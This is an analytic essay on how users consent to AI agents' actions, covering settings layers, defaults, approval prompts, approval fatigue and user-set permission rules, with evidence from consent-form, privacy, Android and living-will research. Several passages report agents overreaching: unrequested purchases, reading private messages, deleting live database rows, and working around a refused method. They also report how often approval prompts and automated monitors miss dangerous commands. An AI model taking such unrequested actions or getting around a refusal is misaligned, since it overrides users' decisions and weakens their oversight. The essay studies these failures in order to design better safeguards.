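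For an agent, the first layer is a named preset, the second a few adjustable settings, and the third the full instructions. ChatGPT has something like this for its style. According to OpenAI, users can keep the default personality or pick one of six others, including Friendly, Candid and Efficient. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the second layer, where users can turn warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and formatting up or down. Users who want more control can write custom instructions. Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, has layers for permissions. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, its menu offers default permissions, full access, or a custom configuration that users write in a settings file.

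### One form in three lengths

Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues tested how much people can learn from a short first layer in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*. They took the consent form from a real trial of a stroke-prevention drug and wrote two shorter versions in plainer language, with tables and timelines. They randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the three forms and asked them 14 questions about it, without letting them look back at it.

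| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomization | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |

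People learned more from the medium form than from either of the others. The short and long forms did not differ significantly in how much people learned. This supports layering, because the short form has a fifth of the words and takes about 6 minutes to read, while the long one takes about 31.

The medium form was both shorter and plainer than the long one, so the trial can't show which change made it do better. The medium and short forms had similar reading levels, so the ten-point difference between them is probably due to what the short form left out. The short form did about as well as the medium one on risk and randomization.

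About 95% of participants felt well informed, whichever form they read, although readers of the long form got a third of the answers wrong. Readers of the short form were more likely to want more information about the study's procedures (14.5%, compared with 2.9% for the long form), so some of them noticed that information was missing.

These participants had more reason to read than someone setting up an agent, because they knew the researchers would test their comprehension and a timer on each page discouraged rushing. But they were healthy people in a simulation, with no personal stake in the answers. The researchers did not preregister their hypothesis and analysis, so readers cannot verify that they expected the medium form to do best.

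The trial also did not test layering itself, because nobody received both a summary and a longer form. Emanuel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who got a short summary along with a standard form routinely ignored the standard form. If people also ignored the medium form when they got the short form with it, their scores would be closer to 69% than 79%.

### Whether people open the second layer

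Perrault and McCullock (2019), in *Concise Consent Forms Appreciated*, gave 429 people a 71-word consent text for an online study and let them continue or learn more. All 429 continued. They liked the process but on average understood only about half of the information in the text. Skipping the details was reasonable, since an online study rarely puts anyone at risk, but the low comprehension of such a short text is more worrying.

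*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, by McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, reports a more direct test. In 2008, 749 internet users each answered questions about one company's privacy policy with the policy in front of them. For three companies, some participants saw the full text and others saw a one-screen summary that linked to it. The table averages the results for those three companies.

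| Question | Correct with full text | Correct with layered version |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 94% | 78% |
| Is there a link for leaving the marketing list? | 52% | 43% |
| May the company share your email address with marketers? | 55% | 57% |
| May the company use your phone number for telemarketing? | 36% | 28% |

Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would get about 33% right. Participants given the layered version answered most questions faster than those given the full text and rated their version easier to understand, even though they made more mistakes.

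Participants did worst when the summary lacked the answer. The summary for O'Reilly, a publisher, included the text about leaving the marketing list, and 92% of its readers answered that question correctly. Microsoft's summary had only a link labeled "Web form", and 18% of its readers answered correctly. Although participants had a question to answer and the full policy was a click away, McDonald and colleagues inferred from the wrong answers that few had opened it. They conclude that a layered notice effectively hides whatever its first page omits.

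A summary can still improve on a full document if it puts the important points first. *Participants Retained Information Best From Highlighted Informed Consent Form* describes an experiment that randomly assigned people with asthma to one of five consent documents. Those whose document had the important information at the top were more likely to answer questions correctly.

Simplifying a notice does not always help, though. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested the techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend for privacy notices, as well as warning boxes that listed the practices people would least expect. They concluded that none of these techniques informed people better or changed what they did (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2016). Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book on the failure of mandatory disclosure. According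 to University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, he and Chilton worried that readers would distrust results that matched their expectations, so they circulated a draft of their paper before they collected the data. This makes it harder to dismiss the finding as a product of their views.

The medical and privacy results may differ because Emanuel's participants expected a test. If so, simpler wording helps people who are already reading but does little to get others to read. A company that makes AI agents should therefore assume that most users will see only the first layer.

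### Who decides when the user does not

The provider chooses the starting value of every setting in the lower layers, and usually selects one preset in advance on the first screen. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. Each compared how often people chose an option when it was already selected with how often they chose it when they had to select it themselves. Selecting the option in advance raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the yes-or-no choices.

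Suppose 40% of users end up with "time saver" when a different preset is the default. An effect of 27 points would raise this to 67% when "time saver" is the default. Two in five of the people with that setting would have it only because of the company's choice, and the company could not identify them.

The effect varied widely. Defaults had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 of the 58 comparisons, had no significant effect in ten, and backfired in two. Their effect was stronger in consumer choices and when people took them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. A shopping agent with a preset marked "recommended" would meet at least the first two conditions.

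The average may also be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented. Correcting for unpublished results cut the average effect of nudges that alter the structure of a choice, such as defaults, from 0.58 to 0.12. The plausible range was 0 to 0.43, so the evidence did not settle whether these nudges had any effect on average.

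Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that this kind of correction assumes true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. An overall average near zero then implies that almost as many nudges backfire as succeed, although 91% of the published estimates are positive. Many failures may be missing from the published record, but it is also possible that most nudges work slightly and a few work very well. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies of defaults and found that, if anything, those studies had larger effects. They warn that their check is unreliable when results vary so much.

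So 27 points is a poor forecast for any particular screen. But the dispute matters less for the lower layers, because people who never open a layer keep all the provider's settings in it. Unless agent users are far more curious than the 429 people who all declined to learn more, most of them will use values the provider chose.

Defaults can influence even serious choices. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports an experiment in which Chinese patients with advanced cancer stated their general goal for end-of-life treatment. Of the patients whose form had life extension already selected, 66.0% chose it, compared with 32.6% of those whose form had comfort already selected. Two versions of the form without a default also produced different results (58.1% and 37.2% chose life extension), so the size of the default's effect is uncertain. The study concludes that these patients did not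 have strong preferences about their treatment goal.

A sceptic can reasonably say that such defaults make the consent meaningless. Someone who has the "time saver" setting because it was already on has not told the company how they weigh time against money. The company then treats its own choice as the user's. European privacy law does not count a failure to object as consent to the use of personal data.

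Forcing everyone to choose may be no better than setting a default. A new user facing seven presets has little basis for picking one and will probably click something to get past the screen. If the default is visible and takes one tap to change, people with a definite view can still choose, and the rest are spared a decision they don't care about.

An organ donation experiment that White (2021) describes in *The Limits of Defaults* gives this defense some support. When donating was the default, 82% of participants chose to donate, compared with 42% when not donating was the default and 79% when they had to choose with no default. Making donation the default therefore produced nearly the same result as asking people, unlike the opposite default.

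An agent company could run the same comparison by asking a sample of new users to choose with nothing preselected, then make the most common answer the default. If 79% want the agent to check before spending over $100, that default will suit most people. But if users are evenly split on whether an hour is worth more than $25, as they may well be, any default will be wrong for about half of them, so the company has more reason to ask each user.

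I think even a well-chosen default is closer to a judgment the company makes on the user's behalf than to the user's own decision. The company should take responsibility for that judgment if the agent buys the wrong present.

### What the label leaves out

A user can also make a deliberate choice on the first screen without knowing that a warmer model can be less accurate. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's Friendly personality as warm and chatty, and tells users that a personality affects only how ChatGPT communicates. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer answers and tested them on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The share of wrong answers rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief.

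The researchers also gave two of the models written instructions to be warm, which is probably closer to how a preset works. Accuracy fell again, but less and not as consistently. Newer models may not have this problem, and the study did not test ChatGPT's presets. Still, users can't tell from the words "warm and chatty" whether the Friendly preset makes ChatGPT more likely to agree with a mistake. Someone would have to test the preset before describing that trade-off.

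The trade-off may also differ between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas on 13 small open models. An agreeable persona made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B much more sycophantic, but had a notably weaker effect on Granite 3.3 2B and GPT-OSS 20B. A model update could therefore make an accurate description of a preset false, even if the preset's name and instructions stayed the same.

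Settings also affect each other. ChatGPT has seven personalities and four characteristics. Each characteristic can be turned up, turned down or left alone, which gives 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations, not counting custom instructions. According to OpenAI, a saved memory that the user prefers serious, professional answers may reduce or override the traits of the chosen personality. A user who reads an accurate description of each setting may still not know what the settings do together.

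The same problem is easier to solve for permissions. Codex has one control for what the agent can reach and another for when it must ask to go further. If the second is set to "never", the agent doesn't stop to ask. With the first set to "read-only", it can then inspect files but presumably cannot change any. With all restrictions removed, it can change or delete anything it can reach. Codex's menu calls the unrestricted combination "full access", so users can choose it by its overall effect instead of working that out from two settings. Each control has three common options, which leaves only nine combinations to describe.

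Nobody can write a line for every combination of value settings, spending limits and memories, but an agent could work out a few consequences of a particular user's combination and show them on the first screen. The user who valued an hour at $30 and set a $250 limit on flights would then read that the agent will book the nine-hour flight to the wedding because the four-hour one costs $300.

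## Just-in-time consent: experiments and usage data on approval prompts

A setup screen can mention the wedding flights only if the agent already knows about the wedding. Just-in-time consent avoids this problem by waiting until there is a particular flight or hamper to approve. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons to expect better decisions when a phone asks for a permission as an app needs it. The user has often just tapped the feature that needs the permission, which shows what it is for, and the app's developer can add an explanation.

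Repetition weakens both advantages. Someone who has approved forty harmless requests has learned that the answer is yes and may stop reading, an effect called habituation. Stopping can even be sensible. Suppose that reading a request properly takes 30 seconds and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, so each reading costs 25 cents. If a careful reader always spots the harm, reading pays off when

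chance that the request is harmful × cost of the harm > 25 cents.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, reading them is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds $250. A user who has seen only harmless requests will probably think the chance of harm is even lower.

### Phones and security warnings

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions during installation, and users had to accept them all or not install the app. In *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and observed another 25. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list, and only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allow.

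Asking users to approve each use instead would have produced far too many prompts. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded what their apps did. On the average phone, apps accessed sensitive data, such as location or text messages, 5,111 times a day, or 213 times an hour. When the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing at the time of a request, the participants said they would have blocked 35% of the requests, most often because the app didn't seem to need the data.

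Android later settled on asking for a permission the first time an app needs it. Bonné and colleagues followed 157 people who used this system for six weeks. They accepted 84% of requests and, right after accepting, were comfortable with 90% of those decisions. In a final survey, they were not at all comfortable with 29% of the permissions the researchers asked about. Part of the difference may come from the wording. Participants saw prompts for access to "storage", while in the survey the researchers asked how they would feel about the app seeing their pictures. The survey also covered apps installed before the study, so the 29% doesn't measure regret alone.

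Wijesekera and colleagues had already pointed out another weakness of asking only once. A person may sensibly grant a permission the first time without expecting the app to use it later in the background. An agent that offers "always allow" after a user approves one email has the same weakness.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research on browser warnings and security dialogs, which found that a warning's design changes how people respond and that people can pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

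### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can ask for permission far more often than a phone does. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, its manual mode requires approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users were approving 93% of these prompts in March 2026, when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* appeared, and 97% by August. That article describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

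Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested users' attention to approval prompts. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

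Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Automated review, in which a second model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the second model allowed, so 110 would have passed both checks.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the command early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

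The last possibility is a good reason not to apply the 13.6% directly to ordinary use, where programmers who could lose a week of their own work have more reason to read the prompts. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, since it made automated review the default for most subscribers the following week. It reports how many dangerous commands the testers refused but not how many safe ones, so the result doesn't show how well they told the two apart.

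Still, real stakes would have to make people much more careful for approval prompts to work. If programmers working on their own projects were three times as likely as the testers to reject a dangerous command, they would still approve 59% of them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests make people careless, but points out that automated review would have let 11% of the commands through.

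The approval rate of 97% is much weaker evidence of carelessness. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97. Users' settings are more revealing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. These users either agreed in advance to actions they had not examined or simply got rid of the prompts.

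Some users watch the agent instead of approving each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting gives users real control when mistakes are reversible, as they often are in programming, but it can't undo an email already sent to a landlord. And a user who doesn't interrupt may not have been watching.

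### Plans, single requests and flagged sessions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinize plans more.

Users have good reasons to give plans more attention than permission requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, and people usually have opinions about how to do something they have just asked for. A command often needs translating before they can judge it. Plans are also rarer, and they arrive before the work begins, while a permission request interrupts it. A user who rejects a plan can expect a better one, but refusing a single command may only delay the work.

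But the rejection rate depends on how often users disagree with the agent as well as how carefully they read. An agent's first plan probably differs from what its user wants more often than a routine command does damage, so a user who read both with equal care would still reject more plans. To separate attention from disagreement, researchers could insert a harmful step into a plan, as Anthropic did with the prompt, and count how many people object.

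Users who send back two plans in five evidently know that they can refuse and what they would prefer. Their approval of the other three is therefore stronger evidence of consent than approval from someone who almost never refuses.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used automated review. It included only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of grade 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review.

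These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the system also flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, ten of which ended in serious harm. If the system flagged 159 sessions under manual approval and 417 under automated review, including all ten harmful ones in each mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions for either mode. Users also chose their own modes, and people with riskier work may have preferred one of them. The comparison agrees with the experiment, but it adds little evidence because of these problems.

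### What the prompt shows

Some prompts would mislead even an attentive reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The agent has filled the file with the raw invoice rows, but the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

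The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different kind of prompt. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
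| The same facts, organized around a statement of the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Readers were told the consequence of the action, but not that the action was forbidden. For the invoices, they read that the agent had built the attachment from raw rows and would send it to the auditor, and they had to compare that with the instruction themselves. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organizing that information around the consequence could be chance, since the plausible range ran from about 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more.

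Even with the barest prompt, people here refused 45% of the harmful requests, a higher share than in Anthropic's experiment. The volunteers and tasks were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Half of the requests here were also harmful, and each person judged only a dozen, so they had little chance to form a habit of saying yes. The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description, and half a minute per prompt is reasonable if an agent asks twice a day, but not if it asks every ten seconds.

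Unclear and excessive prompts also cause trouble outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user did not review the agent's actions individually, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effects clear (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run, so a user can read the whole prompt and still not know what they are permitting. People rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these numbers can't show how often prompts fail.

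### How programmers say they decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected ones (63.6%).

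A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Time pressure had a similar effect on a different interviewee, who described abandoning review when there were three hours left to deliver something.

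The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, probably flatteringly. In the survey, 73% claimed to fully understand what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at greater length, described partial understanding or none. Salerno and colleagues also cite *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment in which people explicitly approved most of the overreach.

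Salerno and colleagues conclude that companies should not treat repeated approval as a preference. A user who approves forty emails in a hurry has not asked the agent to send the next one without approval. An agent that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as standing permission.

Refusals can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. When a user blocks one method, agents often try another way to reach the same goal. That is welcome if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the goal. Someone who won't let an agent buy a gift hamper may want it to find a different present, or may have decided to choose one themselves. A prompt with separate buttons for "not this one"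 and "stop looking" would let them say which.

### When an approval still counts as consent

People consent to an action only if they know roughly what they are permitting and can refuse it. An approval prompt can meet that standard when it comes rarely, concerns something that matters, and states the consequence in plain language. When several steps belong together, one prompt should cover the whole plan. A user who approves "a gift hamper for your mother, up to $120, delivered on Friday with this message" has made one real decision, and the agent would have to ask again only before departing from that plan. Separate requests to open the shop's website, fill the basket, enter the address and write the card would take more clicks and probably get less thought.

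Prompts could be rare in some kinds of work. In its February data, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would ask once in every 125 actions. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. A personal assistant that mostly sends messages and buys things would have to ask more often, or cover more actions in each request.

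ChatGPT Wallet's check on every purchase meets most of these conditions for someone who buys a few things a month through an agent. If the agent also orders the groceries, the face scan could become as automatic as any other click. A standing rule for groceries would then help the user stay attentive when approving the hamper.

Even a good prompt usually describes an action but not the values behind it. A prompt to approve the hamper, for example, doesn't show the photo book that the agent ranked below it. Showing the alternative may not be enough if the agent also recommends an answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts in cause-and-effect statistics analyze data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Four of the analytical decisions had two defensible answers. For each, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would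 favor, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The experts went with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that such decisions depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them.

Since both answers were defensible, the experts were not wrong to agree with the agent, and some may have found its argument convincing. But the coin would have made little difference if they had applied settled views of their own. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

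A company would therefore learn little about its users' values from how often they accept an agent's suggestions. The agent could instead show the hamper and the photo book side by side, with the cost and time for each, and let the user choose before it recommends either. The experiment did not test whether people would then rely more on their own judgment.

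## Rules set in advance: a permission experiment and the record of living wills

Users have to answer approval prompts when they are busy and the agent has already proposed an answer. A standing rule lets them decide once, at a calmer moment, before any particular purchase or message is at stake. For example, someone who has set the rule "never post publicly in my name" doesn't have to judge a proposed post between two meetings.

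Ting Yan tested whether such rules protect people in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered experiment with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They all supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting the morning's email to getting to the airport. Eleven actions were needed for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, reading the user's bank transactions, and reading the user's private messages.

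One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions beforehand and passed ten of them to each participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants in the last group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. No option was preselected.

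| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action (plausible range 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The gap with automated review was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. All three groups let nearly all the necessary actions through. People with rules saw about seven fewer prompts each than people asked to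 approve each action, but the 13 seconds they saved could be due to chance.

### How the overreach got through

Of the 140 rules that the 35 people set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. With seven cases of overreach each, the group faced 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. The remaining 199 came back as prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. The totals are therefore

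15 + 133 = 148 that went through (60.4%)

31 + 66 = 97 that did not (39.6%).

Yan's main explanation is that having a preference differs from committing to it. Someone who chooses "ask" wants to decide case by case and has not yet decided any case. People were reluctant to commit even when their views seemed firm. Before the simulated day, participants had judged two examples from each category. In 22 instances, someone in the rules group gave both examples the same answer, either "never" or go ahead, yet in 10 of these the person then chose "ask" as the rule. The agent later asked about 56 actions of a kind that the person had said it should never take, and people approved 24 of them.

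This explains why the rules did little good, but not why they did harm. Someone with four "ask" rules is in nearly the same position as someone who is asked about every action, and should block about as much. If the rules group had approved its 199 prompts at the 40.3% rate of the group asked about every action, about 80 would have gone through. Adding the 15 that ran automatically gives 95 of 245, or 39%, slightly better than the other group's result. The rules group did worse entirely because it approved prompts more often. It had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions, including the public post (48%, compared with 21% in the group asked about every action).

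Setting rules may itself have made people more willing to approve requests. Someone who told the agent to ask, and then sees it ask, may take the prompt as proof that the safeguard works and become less careful. This is only a guess, which Yan did not test. Approval fatigue is a poor explanation, because the rules group saw far fewer prompts than the people who made every decision themselves.

Part of the difference in approval rates comes from comparing different sets of people. Ten participants had set "never" for private information, so the agent asked about private messages only with the 23 who had chosen "ask", who were presumably more relaxed about it. This inflates the 66.8%, but it can't explain the main result, because the 60.4% of overreach that went through covers all participants.

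The recruitment is a more serious weakness. When the rules group turned out small, Yan recruited more people and assigned them only to that group, so 19 of its 35 members were not part of the original random assignment. Without those 19 the gaps are larger (25.0 and 19.0 points), so they did not create the result, but excluding them leaves only 16 people in the rules group. The study was also run by one researcher and covered one scripted day, with no real money or messages.

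Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, either. The prompts described each action in plain language, and a traveler may be glad of insurance they forgot to request. A person who reads "$12 travel insurance" and says yes has consented to it by any reasonable standard. But the rules did not bring the day's events closer to what people had said beforehand that they wanted. Agreement with those earlier answers was 3.3 points lower than under automated review, a difference that could be chance. People felt equally in control in all three groups, so a company that surveyed its users would not have discovered that one design let through one and a half times as much overreach as another.

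### When "ask" is the wrong choice

"Ask" looks like the cautious option because it sits between "allow" and "never". Whether it is cautious depends on how often the user refuses what they should refuse. Suppose that a share *q* of the actions in a class are unwanted and each does harm *H*. Blocking a wanted action costs the user *B*, reading a prompt costs *c*, and the user refuses an unwanted action with probability *a*. If the user always approves the wanted ones, the average cost per action is

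allow: *qH*

never: (1 − *q*)*B*

ask: *c* + *q*(1 − *a*)*H*.

In an invented example, an agent tidies up files, and one deletion in 20 is a mistake that costs $40 to repair. Deleting a file by hand costs the user $1.25 in time and trouble, and reading a prompt costs 25 cents in time. "Allow" then costs an average of $2.00 per deletion, and "never" costs $1.19, because the user still has to delete 19 in 20 of the files by hand. For a user who refuses 60% of the bad deletions, about the rate at which people who reviewed every action refused overreach, "ask" costs $1.05 and is the best choice. For a user who refuses only a third, like the rules group, "ask" costs $1.58, and "never" is better. Spotting a mistaken deletion is not quite the same task as refusing a lounge pass, but a user who picks "ask" is still relying on their own future attention, with no warning of this on the setup screen.

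Private information was the clearest case for a "never" rule in Yan's experiment, because both actions in that category were overreach and blocking them would have lost nothing useful. The 23 people who chose "ask" approved 32 of their 46 prompts. Had they chosen "never", the total that went through would have fallen from 148 to 116. But they could not have known that both actions would be overreach, and an agent might need to search someone's messages for an address. The other three categories mixed necessary actions with overreach, and "never" rules there blocked 11 necessary actions.

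Yan suggests that the setup screen preview some actions that would trigger prompts and estimate how often those prompts would appear. An agent could also detect that a user always approves messages to one colleague and propose a rule covering only that colleague. The user would have to confirm the rule before it took effect.

Even a "never" rule works only if the software recognizes the actions it covers. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories based on their descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. These errors would affect a real product, but they did not affect the experiment because the participants' simulated day used categories that Yan had checked by hand.

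### Living wills

Medicine has a longer record with rules set in advance. In a living will, people state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide, such as not being put on a ventilator. American law has promoted living wills since 1990. In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) argue that the policy has failed and that better forms would not fix it. They write that for living wills to work, people must have them, know what they will want, and state it clearly. The document must then reach whoever is making the decision, and that person must understand and follow it.

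Software solves some of these problems. An agent can require a rule during setup and is unlikely to lose it. By contrast, only 16% of the hospital charts checked for 182 patients with living wills contained the document. But knowing what they will want is as hard for users as for patients. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study in which 201 elderly people considered the same treatment described in different ways. They accepted it 12% of the time when the description was negative and 30% when it was positive, and 77% changed their minds at least once.

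Stating a wish clearly was just as difficult. The earliest living wills expressed general wishes, which were too vague to settle anything. Their designers then wrote detailed questionnaires, which asked more than patients could understand. The next attempt was the "values history", an account of the patient's broad beliefs from which a doctor was supposed to infer specific answers. Fagerlin and Schneider doubt that anyone can draw useful conclusions from the platitudes in these documents, and quote Justice Holmes: "General propositions do not decide concrete cases." When Schneider asked people what their own living wills said, the most common answer was that they didn't want to be a vegetable. A statement like "My time matters more than my money" would give an AI agent similarly little help in choosing a birthday present.

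Wills that distribute property work much better than living wills because, as Fagerlin and Schneider explain, most people have little to leave and few plausible heirs, lawyers have refined the standard wording for centuries, and courts apply default rules when the wording is unclear. A $120 limit on presents has similar advantages. It covers a narrow question in a unit that everyone interprets the same way, and a program can check it.

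Living wills also made patients and their relatives more confident that the relatives understood the patient's wishes. But in a randomized trial, relatives who consulted the document predicted those wishes no better than relatives who had not seen it. Emergency doctors who had never met the patient did predict better with it. Written rules may therefore be most useful when the decision-maker doesn't know the person, as with a newly installed agent.

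### How long preferences last

A rule set in advance also has to keep matching what the person wants. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies that measured whether preferences changed, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients and reached a less encouraging conclusion. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once.

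These results conflict less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable after a single change, and some of their studies asked the same patients up to seven times, while the older studies typically asked twice. If a patient has a 10% chance of changing their mind between one interview and the next, the share who have changed at least once after *n* further interviews is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

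which is 10% after one and 47% after six. Murali and colleagues did find more change in studies with more interviews. A standing rule can thus suit its author on most days and still be wrong at some point for about half the people who set one. It should come up for review occasionally, particularly after a change in the user's circumstances.

Reviewers also disagree about how much change counts as large. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* cites a 2022 study by Campos and colleagues as evidence of "considerable shifts" in what patients wanted. Murali and colleagues cite the same study as an example of little change, since fewer than a quarter of its patients changed their goals.

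If broad values lasted longer than specific choices, an agent could store a user's values and work out the choices from them. Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between the two, but *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* gives some evidence that values do last longer. Frail older people rated the importance of six aims up to three times over 24 weeks, and for five of the aims, including comfort and independence, at least 80% of people gave stable ratings. But most participants rated those five as important, so a doctor could have guessed their answers. They disagreed about the sixth aim, extending life, which 43% called important at the start, and only 61% gave it stable ratings. An agent has little need to ask about values that nearly everyone shares. It has to ask about those on which people differ, and in this study the contested value was the least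 stable.

This is limited evidence for a general rule. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) examined 39 studies and found that most research concerns specific treatments and little of it covers what matters most to people.

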